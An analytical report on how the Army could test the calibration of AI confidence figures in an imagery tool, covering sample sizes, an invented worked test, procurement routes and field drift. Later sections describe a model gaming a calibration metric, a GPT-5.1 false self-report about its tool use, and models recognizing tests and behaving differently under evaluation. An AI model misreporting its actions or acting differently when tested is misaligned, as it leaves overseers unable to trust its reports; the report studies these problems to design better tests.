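The second criterion is there because accurate figures don't help if analysts ignore them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI systems, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question raised appropriate switching by 12 percent. The paper also cites a 2020 medical study by Tschandl and colleagues in which doctors' diagnoses improved more with AI advice that included confidence than with advice that didn't. Diagnosis is closer to an imagery analyst's work than a quiz is, so confidence figures may influence analysts using this tool more than the first study suggests.

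People can also make too little use of good advice. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) got 37.0 percent of answers right on their own and 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer. The AI had been right about 76 percent of the time in the past, as the researchers had told them, so accepting every answer would probably have served them much better. When the researchers added explanations, participants became more confident, but their accuracy stayed at about 49 percent. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a similar result from Steyvers and colleagues, whose 301 participants trusted AI answers more when the explanations were longer but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A survey of analysts' confidence would therefore be a poor substitute for a record of what they did.

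An analyst's own confidence matters too. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgments shifts toward the confidence the AI states. Participants whose self-confidence was poorly calibrated also made less accurate final decisions with the AI. The correlation between poor calibration and accuracy was −0.215 when the AI served as an adviser, which accounts for less than 5 percent of the variation, and −0.425 when it acted as an equal partner. With little extra effort, testers could ask analysts for their own confidence before showing them the tool's figure. If the decisions turned out badly, testers could use those answers to help determine whether the analysts had misjudged the tool or their own judgment.

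One finding puts the two criteria in conflict. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) improved people's decisions by adding a correction to a calibrated model. The correction came from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh risks. Kahneman and Tversky estimated in 1992 that people treat a 90 percent chance of winning roughly as if it were 71 percent. The same paper cites a survey experiment in which AI models that overstated their confidence led to more accurate joint decisions. A supplier could use such results to justify showing 97 percent when the tool is right 90 percent of the time.

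The calibration criterion should prevent the reported figure from being inflated, even if some decisions are worse as a result. A figure inflated to suit a hesitant analyst would mislead a trusting one, and staff officers who receive it later would have no reason to discount it. If analysts undervalue a true 90 percent, the Army can change their training. None of these studies tested military imagery analysts, so the drafters can't take a threshold from this research and have to measure analysts' decisions directly.

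### Measures and thresholds

Four measures cover the issue:

| Measure | Threshold | Fault it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of identifications marked 90 percent that are right, in each condition | At least 90 percent | Overconfidence |
| Share of the tool's errors that it marked 70 or 50 percent | At least 70 percent | Too many errors among the confident answers |
| Share of all identifications marked 90 percent | At least 40 percent | Hedging on everything |
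| Time lost per picture to second looks and wrong reports | Less than 10 minutes | Figures that analysts ignore or misuse |

The time limit comes from the procedure, since checking every picture would take exactly ten minutes each. The 40 percent minimum depends on someone in the brigade deciding that a smaller saving isn't worth the price. An unchecked report at 90 percent accuracy saves four minutes on average, so a tool that marks 40 percent of its identifications that way saves at most 1.6 minutes per picture. The 70 percent figure for marked errors is a guess, so the plan should list it as provisional and name the official who will confirm it.

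Two analysts would see each picture, one with the tool's confidence figure and one without. If analysts who see the figures lose as much time as those who do not, the figures are not helping them, however well calibrated they are. If analysts can type requests to the tool, testers would also check whether impatient wording changes the confidence it reports.

### How many pictures the test needs

The test must distinguish a tool that is right 90 percent of the time, as it claims, from one that is right only 80 percent of the time. The usual approximation for the number of reports is

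n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the claimed hit rate and p₁ is the lower rate that testers want to catch. The factor 1.645 limits the risk of failing a tool whose claim is true to 5 percent, and 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of catching one at the lower rate. With 0.9 and 0.8, the result is

n = [(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.1]² = 68.9

so testers need about 69 independent reports. The formula treats hits as a smooth quantity, though, and they come in whole numbers. By an exact calculation, 69 reports give only a 75 percent chance of catching the weaker tool, and 78 are needed for 80 percent. With 78 reports, the tool fails if 13 or more are wrong. That is one in six, which happens to be the error rate at which unchecked reports stop saving time.

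These numbers apply to one confidence level in one condition. Testing by day and night, with vehicles in the open or partly hidden, makes four conditions and requires 312 reports at 90 percent. If the tool reports 90 percent confidence for half of its pictures, testers need 624 pictures. Detecting a ten-point shortfall at the 70 and 50 percent levels as well would take about 136 and 153 reports per condition. Analysts should check pictures at those levels anyway, so it is enough to detect a 20-point shortfall, which takes about 35 and 37 reports. The other 78 pictures in each condition can provide these reports if they divide fairly evenly between the two levels.

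The figure of 78 reports assumes that their errors are independent. If one picture shows five trucks from the same convoy and the tool misidentifies one, it will probably misidentify the others. With five vehicles per picture and a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, testers would need 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as many reports, or 172 instead of 78. It is simpler to score one vehicle per picture and take the pictures from many flights.

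Testing four conditions also gives a good tool four chances to fail by bad luck. A tool that is right exactly 90 percent of the time in every condition would fail at least one of them in about 17 percent of tests. The plan could allow one repeat, with new pictures, for any condition with 13 to 15 errors, and treat 16 or more as a failure. This cuts the risk to about 2 percent, but the chance of passing a condition where the true hit rate is 80 percent rises from 19 to 25 percent.

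The design also gives the supplier the benefit of the doubt. Without the repeat rule, a tool that is right 85 percent of the time would pass a condition about 61 percent of the time. The Army could instead require evidence, at 95 percent confidence, that the tool's hit rate is above 80 percent. By the same approximation, a tool that is right 90 percent of the time would need 83 reports for an 80 percent chance of passing. Shifting the burden of proof this way would take little extra testing, and is worthwhile where a mistake would be worse than losing an hour of drone time.

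### A result and a verdict

The invented test produces these results for identifications marked 90 percent:

| Condition | Wrong, out of 78 | Share right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, in the open | 5 | 94 percent | Pass |
| Day, partly hidden | 9 | 88 percent | Pass |
| Night, in the open | 10 | 87 percent | Pass |
| Night, partly hidden | 19 | 76 percent | Fail |

Two of the passing figures are below 90 percent, but chance could explain the shortfalls. It doesn't explain the 19 errors, because a tool with a true 90 percent hit rate would make at least that many in fewer than one test in 1,000. Overall, 86 percent of the 312 identifications were correct, which looks like a near miss and hides where the problem is.

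The tool does better on the other measures. It made 168 errors in the 624 pictures and marked 125 of them, or 74 percent, as doubtful. It marked half of its identifications 90 percent. The analysts who saw its figures asked for 280 second looks and sent 53 wrong reports:

time lost per picture = (280 × 10 + 53 × 60) / 624 = 9.6 minutes

Those who worked without the confidence figures lost 11.3 minutes, so the figures seem to have helped. The result of 9.6 minutes meets the limit of 10, but it would have been 10.3 with 60 wrong reports instead of 53. The test therefore doesn't show that the tool saves time compared with checking everything.

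Much of the loss came from partly hidden vehicles at night. Analysts checked only 6 of the 78 identifications marked 90 percent in those conditions and sent 18 wrong reports. The checks and wrong reports together took up 1,140 minutes, while checking all 78 would have taken 780.

The issue is unsatisfactory. The tool missed its calibration criterion in a condition the brigade can expect every night, and the analysts made errors by relying on it. The program manager could try to avoid delaying full production by citing the three conditions in which the tool did well and proposing to change it to show 70 percent confidence instead of 90 for partly hidden vehicles at night.

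The repair would also lower the share of identifications marked 90 percent from 50 to 37.5 percent, just below the 40 percent minimum. But if analysts then checked every relabeled picture, the average loss would drop to 9.0 minutes. The minimum exists to protect the time saved, which would grow, so an evaluator could reasonably excuse the shortfall and give that reason in writing. The repair would still need a test on new pictures, because the engineers would have chosen it after seeing the old ones.

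### Whether it deserves to be a critical issue

Whether this question merits a critical issue depends on what would happen if the answer were "no." A critic could object that it isn't a mission question, since the brigade's mission is to find the enemy and stated confidence is a feature of one tool. But the Army wants this tool because it saves second looks. If analysts can't tell which identifications to trust, they have to check every picture, and most of the reason for buying the tool disappears. In a brigade that requires a second look at every picture anyway, a misleading confidence figure would be a nuisance and wouldn't merit a critical issue.

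The lack of a requirement is a harder problem. Army criteria normally come from requirements documents, and a supplier that never promised calibrated confidence can fairly complain about failing a test of it. The Department of Defense manual requires programs to measure user trust but sets no required level. It also requires contracts to give testers access to a method and metrics for testing AI components, documentation of the training data, and results from evaluations of the algorithms. Drafters could include calibration in those metrics before anyone signs. An evaluator who added the criterion just before the test would be writing a requirement, which is the users' job.

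Much of the calibration testing also belongs in developmental testing, where engineers can score thousands of labeled pictures without needing analysts. Data from such a test could count toward the verdict if the pictures came from the brigade's drones and the supplier hadn't seen them. But a laboratory test can't show what analysts do with the confidence figures during a busy shift, and the studies of stated confidence give little reason to assume that analysts will use the figures well. The time lost per picture also has to be measured in an operational test.

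In many plans, stated confidence should come under a wider issue, such as whether the imagery cell can find and report enemy vehicles in time for the brigade to act. This limits the number of issues, and the calibration criterion can still keep its own threshold. An evaluator might let a high detection rate outweigh poor calibration, so the plan should specify that good results elsewhere can't offset a calibration failure. A separate issue makes sense where stated confidence replaces a human check, as it does in this brigade.

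### Which programs could carry the issue

The acquisition pathway affects whether a plan would include such an issue. For programs on the software pathway, the Department of Defense manual requires the plan to describe how testers will evaluate suitability, including user trust, usability, workload and training, while new releases keep arriving. The plan must also explain how testing will inform the annual value assessment, a review of what the software delivers. The imagery tool would suit this pathway well. An automated test could score its calibration at every release, and analysts could repeat the decision test each year.

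Under the same manual, a plan for a purchased service "will primarily focus" instead on the risks to survivability in contested cyberspace and on interoperability. The word "primarily" leaves room for other subjects, and the plan must list the outcomes the service should achieve and, for a performance-based purchase, the metrics for them. A buyer who wanted reliable confidence figures could specify them there. If the buyer didn't, testers could follow the manual's emphasis by checking only that the service withstands attackers and exchanges data with other systems.

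Palantir's Maven Smart System is the closest real counterpart to the imagery tool. It grew out of a 2017 project to detect objects in surveillance footage and now also tracks targets and recommends weapons. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, showed how a few clicks turn an object on the screen into a detection, which then moves into a workflow for choosing how to strike it. A confident misidentification could therefore do much more harm than wasting an hour of drone time.

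Stanley called Maven a "software-as-a-service product." A software subscription doesn't have to follow the manual's rules for services, but the pathway chosen would determine whether the plan has a specific entry on user trust. The Pentagon signed a $480 million contract for Maven in May 2024 and raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. In a March 2026 memo, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. According to DefenseScoop, he wrote that the change would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards." Several commands were already using Maven in real conflicts by then, so any new test would come after the decision to field it.

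Maven could qualify for the test director's oversight on cost, high-level interest or military importance. DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2025 has no chapter on Maven, but the office oversaw far more systems than it gave chapters to, so Maven may still have been under oversight. Oversight would give the director a way to add the missing criterion. The office approved 28 plans in fiscal 2025 and rejected only one, but it often attached conditions, such as testing every capability the system is meant to have.

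The Pentagon acquired its general-purpose language models by quicker routes. In July 2025, CDAO (2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI under a "commercial-first approach." DefenseScoop and Anthropic describe the OpenAI and Anthropic awards as prototype "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many of the usual procurement rules. Such an agreement is a type of contract, not one of the manual's pathways, so it doesn't by itself determine what test plan a tool needs.

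GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok joined it on August 31, 2026, and both are cleared for sensitive unclassified data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). A plan to add Anthropic's Claude fell through over contract limits on using it for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, not over its performance in a test. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Military Times, 2026) cites a former official who said that preparing models for the platform requires security testing involving the Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency.

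Officials don't intend GenAI.mil for combat, but its output can still affect operations. Using it, nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps took six weeks to write a complete operations order for an exercise. The department told Congress that this work normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. For that use, the issue might be "Can staff officers rely on the tool's warnings when deciding which statements in a draft order to check?" Testers could score each statement in the draft and record which ones the officers checked.

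The manual requires a plan to support a decision. The department has already given more than a million users access to these models, so the remaining decisions are about contract renewals, new releases and new uses. A program office would have to tie the issue to one of those.

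## Whether a passed test would hold in the field

Anyone who renews a contract, accepts a new release or approves a new use relies on an earlier test. That test supports the decision only if the system still behaves as it did then. A model's reports of uncertainty can stop matching its accuracy if conditions change, the supplier updates the model, the supplier has trained the model to do well on the measure, or the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

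### New conditions

An image model computes a score for each possible label and converts the scores into a confidence. Engineers tune the conversion on familiar pictures, often by dividing the scores by a constant T, a method known as temperature scaling. With two labels whose scores differ by d, the formula is

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Suppose a tool scores "tank" 4 points above "truck" in many clear pictures and is right in 88 percent of them. Engineers set T to 2, so the tool reports 88 percent. In haze it still scores "tank" 4 points higher and still reports 88 percent, but it is right only 65 percent of the time. Raising T to 6.5 would correct the reports for hazy pictures, but the tool would then report 65 percent for the clear ones too. (These figures are invented.)

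Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured the effect on overhead imagery. They tested 16 encoders (networks that turn a picture into numbers a small classifier can label) under simulated clouds and other disturbances. On two sets of clear color pictures, encoders trained on satellite or aerial images and encoders trained on everyday photographs both had calibration errors of about 2 points. Under heavy cloud, the error rose to 44 points for those trained on satellite or aerial images and 25 points for those trained on everyday photographs. A buyer who compared them only on clear pictures would not have seen this difference.

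Thick cloud can hide an object completely, so low accuracy is understandable, but the models' confidence should fall too. At the heaviest cloud setting, they were right only 15 percent of the time on average. Even if they had been allowed to decline when their confidence was low, they would still have answered for almost every picture.

The clouds were artificial, though, and the researchers trained only the final classifier, so a supplier that retrained the whole network might do better. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied 420 models on eight tasks under real changes, such as new hospital scanners and locations. Calibration held up better in models that started from a large pretrained network, and combining several models' predictions in an ensemble improved it further. But methods that improved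 calibration under new conditions often made it worse under familiar ones, as in the haze example.

Lehmann and colleagues found that ensembles couldn't offset the damage from their simulated disturbances. Another of their methods roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear pictures. The two studies are compatible, because an ensemble can improve calibration without fully restoring it.

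A unit could lose a lot of time if a tool performs worse in the field than in its test. Suppose the infantry brigade's vehicle tool passes its test and the brigade then moves to a desert, where dust leaves only 60 percent of the identifications marked 90 percent correct. Acting on ten of these reports without checking them would save 100 minutes of checking but waste 240 minutes of drone time.

Testers can prepare for some of this. The Department of Defense manual on AI-enabled systems requires an independent set of test data with both familiar and unfamiliar examples, and suggests measuring how closely the data resemble the real environment. But testers can include only the conditions they foresee. DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that black box components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios, although it doesn't cover decision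 aids that don't physically act, such as the vehicle tool.

Monitoring after fielding is the remedy for unforeseen conditions. The manual requires the test and evaluation master plan to include a monitoring plan that identifies changes in the design or environment that may call for more testing. Testers must also enable "timely detection of data drift," a gradual change in the inputs. A program can detect that pictures have become hazier without determining whether the tool's answers are right, so drift detection is quick but shows only that something may be wrong.

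Measuring accuracy in the field requires the true answers. The brigade gets many of them anyway, because it sends a drone for a closer look after each report. If it needs 78 reports to detect a ten-point shortfall, as in the original test, it would have enough after eight nights at ten confident reports a night. For a condition that produces one report a week, it would need a year and a half. The brigade would also learn little about vehicles that analysts decided not to report. In a unit that used the tool to choose targets for strikes, the true answer might come too late or never.

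### Updates after the verdict

A test result applies to the version tested. The Department of Defense manual notes that training on the same data twice can produce two different models, and that compressing a model for other hardware may change its behavior. A chatbot's supplier can also change the standing instructions sent with every user's request.

There is little direct evidence on how calibration changes from one release to the next. OpenAI's newer small model gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini, but an update could also lead to more wrong answers.

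*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a false self-report that arrived with an update, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, later used replayed conversations to predict how often GPT-5.4 would do the same. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between their simulation and the live product. Even developers with full access to a model can badly underestimate how often a new version will misreport what it did.

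They also found that rates of misbehavior typically varied more during the life of one release than between neighboring releases. The cause is uncertain because OpenAI changed its standing instructions and other settings in the same period. Still, the finding suggests that retesting only at new version numbers would miss some important changes.

The manual requires criteria that trigger a new test after fielding, but leaves the program manager to set them. For the vehicle tool, the plan might read: "Repeat the calibration test whenever the supplier changes the model, its instructions or its compression, or the brigade changes its cameras. Keep the old version in service until the new one passes." The second sentence depends on being able to go back to an earlier version, and the manual also includes an instruction for testers to support this.

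A trigger works only if the Army learns of the change. A company that runs a model on its own servers can alter it without the user noticing, so the contract has to require notice or, better, a fixed version. Frequent retests also make a good tool more likely to fail at least once by chance. For the vehicle tool, the risk of such a failure was about 17 percent per test. With four updates a year and new pictures each time, a good tool would fail at least once in about half the years. Allowing one repeat after a narrow failure, as in the worked example, would lower the risk to about 8 percent.

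### Training to the measure

A supplier that knows it must meet a limit on calibration error has a reason to train its model to meet that limit. This is good if the model's reports become more informative. But a model can also lower its calibration error by learning how often it is right on each kind of picture, without assessing the answer it has just given.

A tool that looked only at the clock could do this. Suppose it is right in 90 of 100 daytime pictures and 50 of 100 nighttime pictures, and reports 90 percent for every daytime picture and 50 percent for every nighttime one. It would meet all four thresholds in the brigade's example:

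| Measure | Result | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of identifications marked 90 percent that are right | 90 percent | At least 90 percent |
| Share of errors marked as doubtful | 50 of 60, or 83 percent | At least 70 percent |
| Share of identifications marked 90 percent | 50 percent | At least 40 percent |
| Time lost per picture, if analysts check every night picture | (10 × 60 + 100 × 10) / 200 = 8 minutes | Less than 10 minutes |

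The brigade could get the same benefit by ordering analysts to check every picture taken at night. If the enemy began to camouflage its vehicles by day, the tool would still report 90 percent.

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, found a milder version of this in models that answer questions about pictures. Calibration training had cut one model's calibration error from 40 points to 8. To see what the confidence depended on, they took a smaller model from the same family, replaced parts of its written work with different content and measured its confidence again. Replacing the model's description of the picture left its confidence almost unchanged in about 40 percent of cases before calibration training and 82 to 90 percent after it. Replacing the answer had almost no effect in 58 to 72 percent of cases before the training and 78 to 89 percent after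 it, so the training had made the model's confidence less dependent on its own answer.

The researchers also hid the model's reasoning a quarter at a time. Its confidence fell slightly at first, then rose again when all of the reasoning was hidden. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" didn't consistently lower the model's confidence either.

These models were small, and this part of the study used mathematical problems. The models could still see the picture and the question, so their confidence may have reflected a fair estimate of the question's difficulty. Such an estimate is somewhat useful, but it doesn't help an analyst find the wrong answer among equally hard pictures. *VL-Calibration* (2026), which introduced the training method, also found that confident errors remained, and that most of them came from the model describing things that weren't in the picture.

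The usual remedy is to withhold test data from the developer. The Department of Defense manual provides for an ordinary test set, which developers and testers share, and an independent one, which developers never see. The independent set must not overlap with the data used for training, tuning or ordinary testing. The operational test agency reserves this set with help from a "trusted agent" whom the program manager appoints. The manual excludes generative AI, but a program office could adopt the same rule for a chatbot.

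Withholding the data prevents a model from passing by memorizing the answers. It wouldn't catch the tool that reads the clock, because new pictures with the same difference between day and night would give the same scores. To catch it, testers have to check whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones within each condition. The clock-reading tool has an AUROC of 0.74 over all 200 pictures, as good as the useful tool described earlier, but only 0.5 over the daytime pictures. The plan for the vehicle tool should therefore add a minimum for discrimination within each condition.

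Withheld data also become less useful as they are reused. Each time testers tell a supplier that its tool failed on partly hidden vehicles at night, the supplier learns something about the withheld set. The manual calls for the independent set to grow over time, which helps, but this requires paying for new flights and for people to establish what each picture shows.

### Evaluation awareness

The remaining problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model behaves differently as a result, its test scores are a poor guide to its behavior in use.

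In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied whether AI models recognize tests. They examined part of the training of OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve its capabilities and came before any safety training. They used alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to a March 2026 post by OpenAI, the share of these tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned alignment testing rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent, though the developers hadn't trained the model on tests of this kind. The researchers also found that recognizing a test affected how often the model misbehaved.

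Newer studies use different methods, so their figures aren't comparable. Some count how often a model says, unprompted, that it might be in a test, as OpenAI did. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a UK AI Security Institute report, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models simulated safety research tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3 percent of cases when it reasoned in writing first, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 percent.

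Counting a model's unprompted mentions of testing can miss many cases where it knows it is being tested. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a language model called Beam mentioned testing about as often in most safety tests as in ordinary use. Beam's developers caution that a lack of such remarks isn't evidence that the model is unaware of being tested.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models directly whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than that company's older ones. These scores measure how well models can recognize a test when asked, but a model may never consider the question otherwise.

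Evaluators can also examine a network's internal signals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reported that such signals distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in all six open-weight models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. Such a signal doesn't show that the model uses the distinction.

None of these studies measured whether a model states its confidence differently when it recognizes a test, so the risk to uncertainty reports is inferred from other kinds of behavior. The inference is reasonable, because a model that is more careful under test would get a better calibration score than it would in the field, but nobody knows how large the effect is.

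### Tests that resemble ordinary use

If a model can't distinguish a test from ordinary work, it can't adjust its behavior to the test. Williams and colleagues replayed the openings of real conversations, had a new model write the next response and scored the result. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 percent of standard test transcripts as tests, but only 5.38 percent of real conversations. The replayed conversations came close to the real ones, with rates on three measures of evaluation awareness within a factor of 2.6 of those in ordinary use.

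Souly and colleagues made their tests more realistic by imitating the coding tool their staff used. On ordinary coding tasks, models compared a test with a real session and tried to pick out the test. The best model was right 62 percent of the time, and most did worse than chance. The models still recognized tests that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. Some of this recognition may be unavoidable, because a model rarely encounters such an opportunity in ordinary work. Military testers face the same difficulty when they test a wartime task in peacetime.

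Replaying conversations also requires records of real use, which usually belong to the developer. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of chats instead, their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 rather than 1.75. The Army could replay its own requests for a tool it already uses, but not for one it has yet to field. Replay can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing among a million replayed ones.

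An operational test has an advantage over a laboratory benchmark because its realistic conditions remove many of the cues a model could use to recognize a test. For the vehicle tool, testers could mix the scored pictures into an ordinary shift, with the same file format and requests as the other pictures.

### Hardware, image classifiers and chatbots

This problem is small for conventional hardware. Soldiers know when they are in a test and may try harder, but their radar's built-in test compares a voltage with a limit the same way on a range and in combat. The underlying distinction, according to the Department of Defense manual, is that people write a conventional system's decision logic by hand, while an AI system derives its logic from patterns in data.

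Handwritten software can behave differently in a test than in the field. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars had software that recognized emissions tests. But engineers had to write that software, and investigators could look for it in the code. o3 began to mention alignment tests more often without anyone training it on them, and there is no equivalent line of code to inspect.

A supplier could reply, with good reason, that a tool that only states its confidence in an image label is closer to the radar than to o3. A simple classifier receives a picture and returns a label and a number. It doesn't read instructions or reason in writing about its situation. OpenAI's figures also support this reply, because o3's mentions of alignment tests stayed at zero on capability tests throughout training, and identifying a vehicle is a capability task.

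The second point is weaker than it looks. OpenAI found that o3's reasoning about grading and oversight, which is a broader category than recognizing an alignment test, also increased on capability tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified nearly all capability tests as tests, largely because of obvious features such as exam-style questions. The zero therefore applies only to one narrow kind of remark and doesn't show that models treat capability tests as ordinary work.

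The reply is convincing for a classifier trained only on labeled pictures, but not for a general language model that identifies vehicles when an analyst uploads a picture and types a request. The classifier could still do better in a test than in the field, for example because the test pictures were sharper, but monitoring can detect that change in conditions. Both products might show the analyst the same label and the same 90 percent confidence, so the plan has to state which kind of model produces them. For the general model, testers should compare the confidence it shows in the test with the confidence it shows for similar pictures on ordinary shifts.
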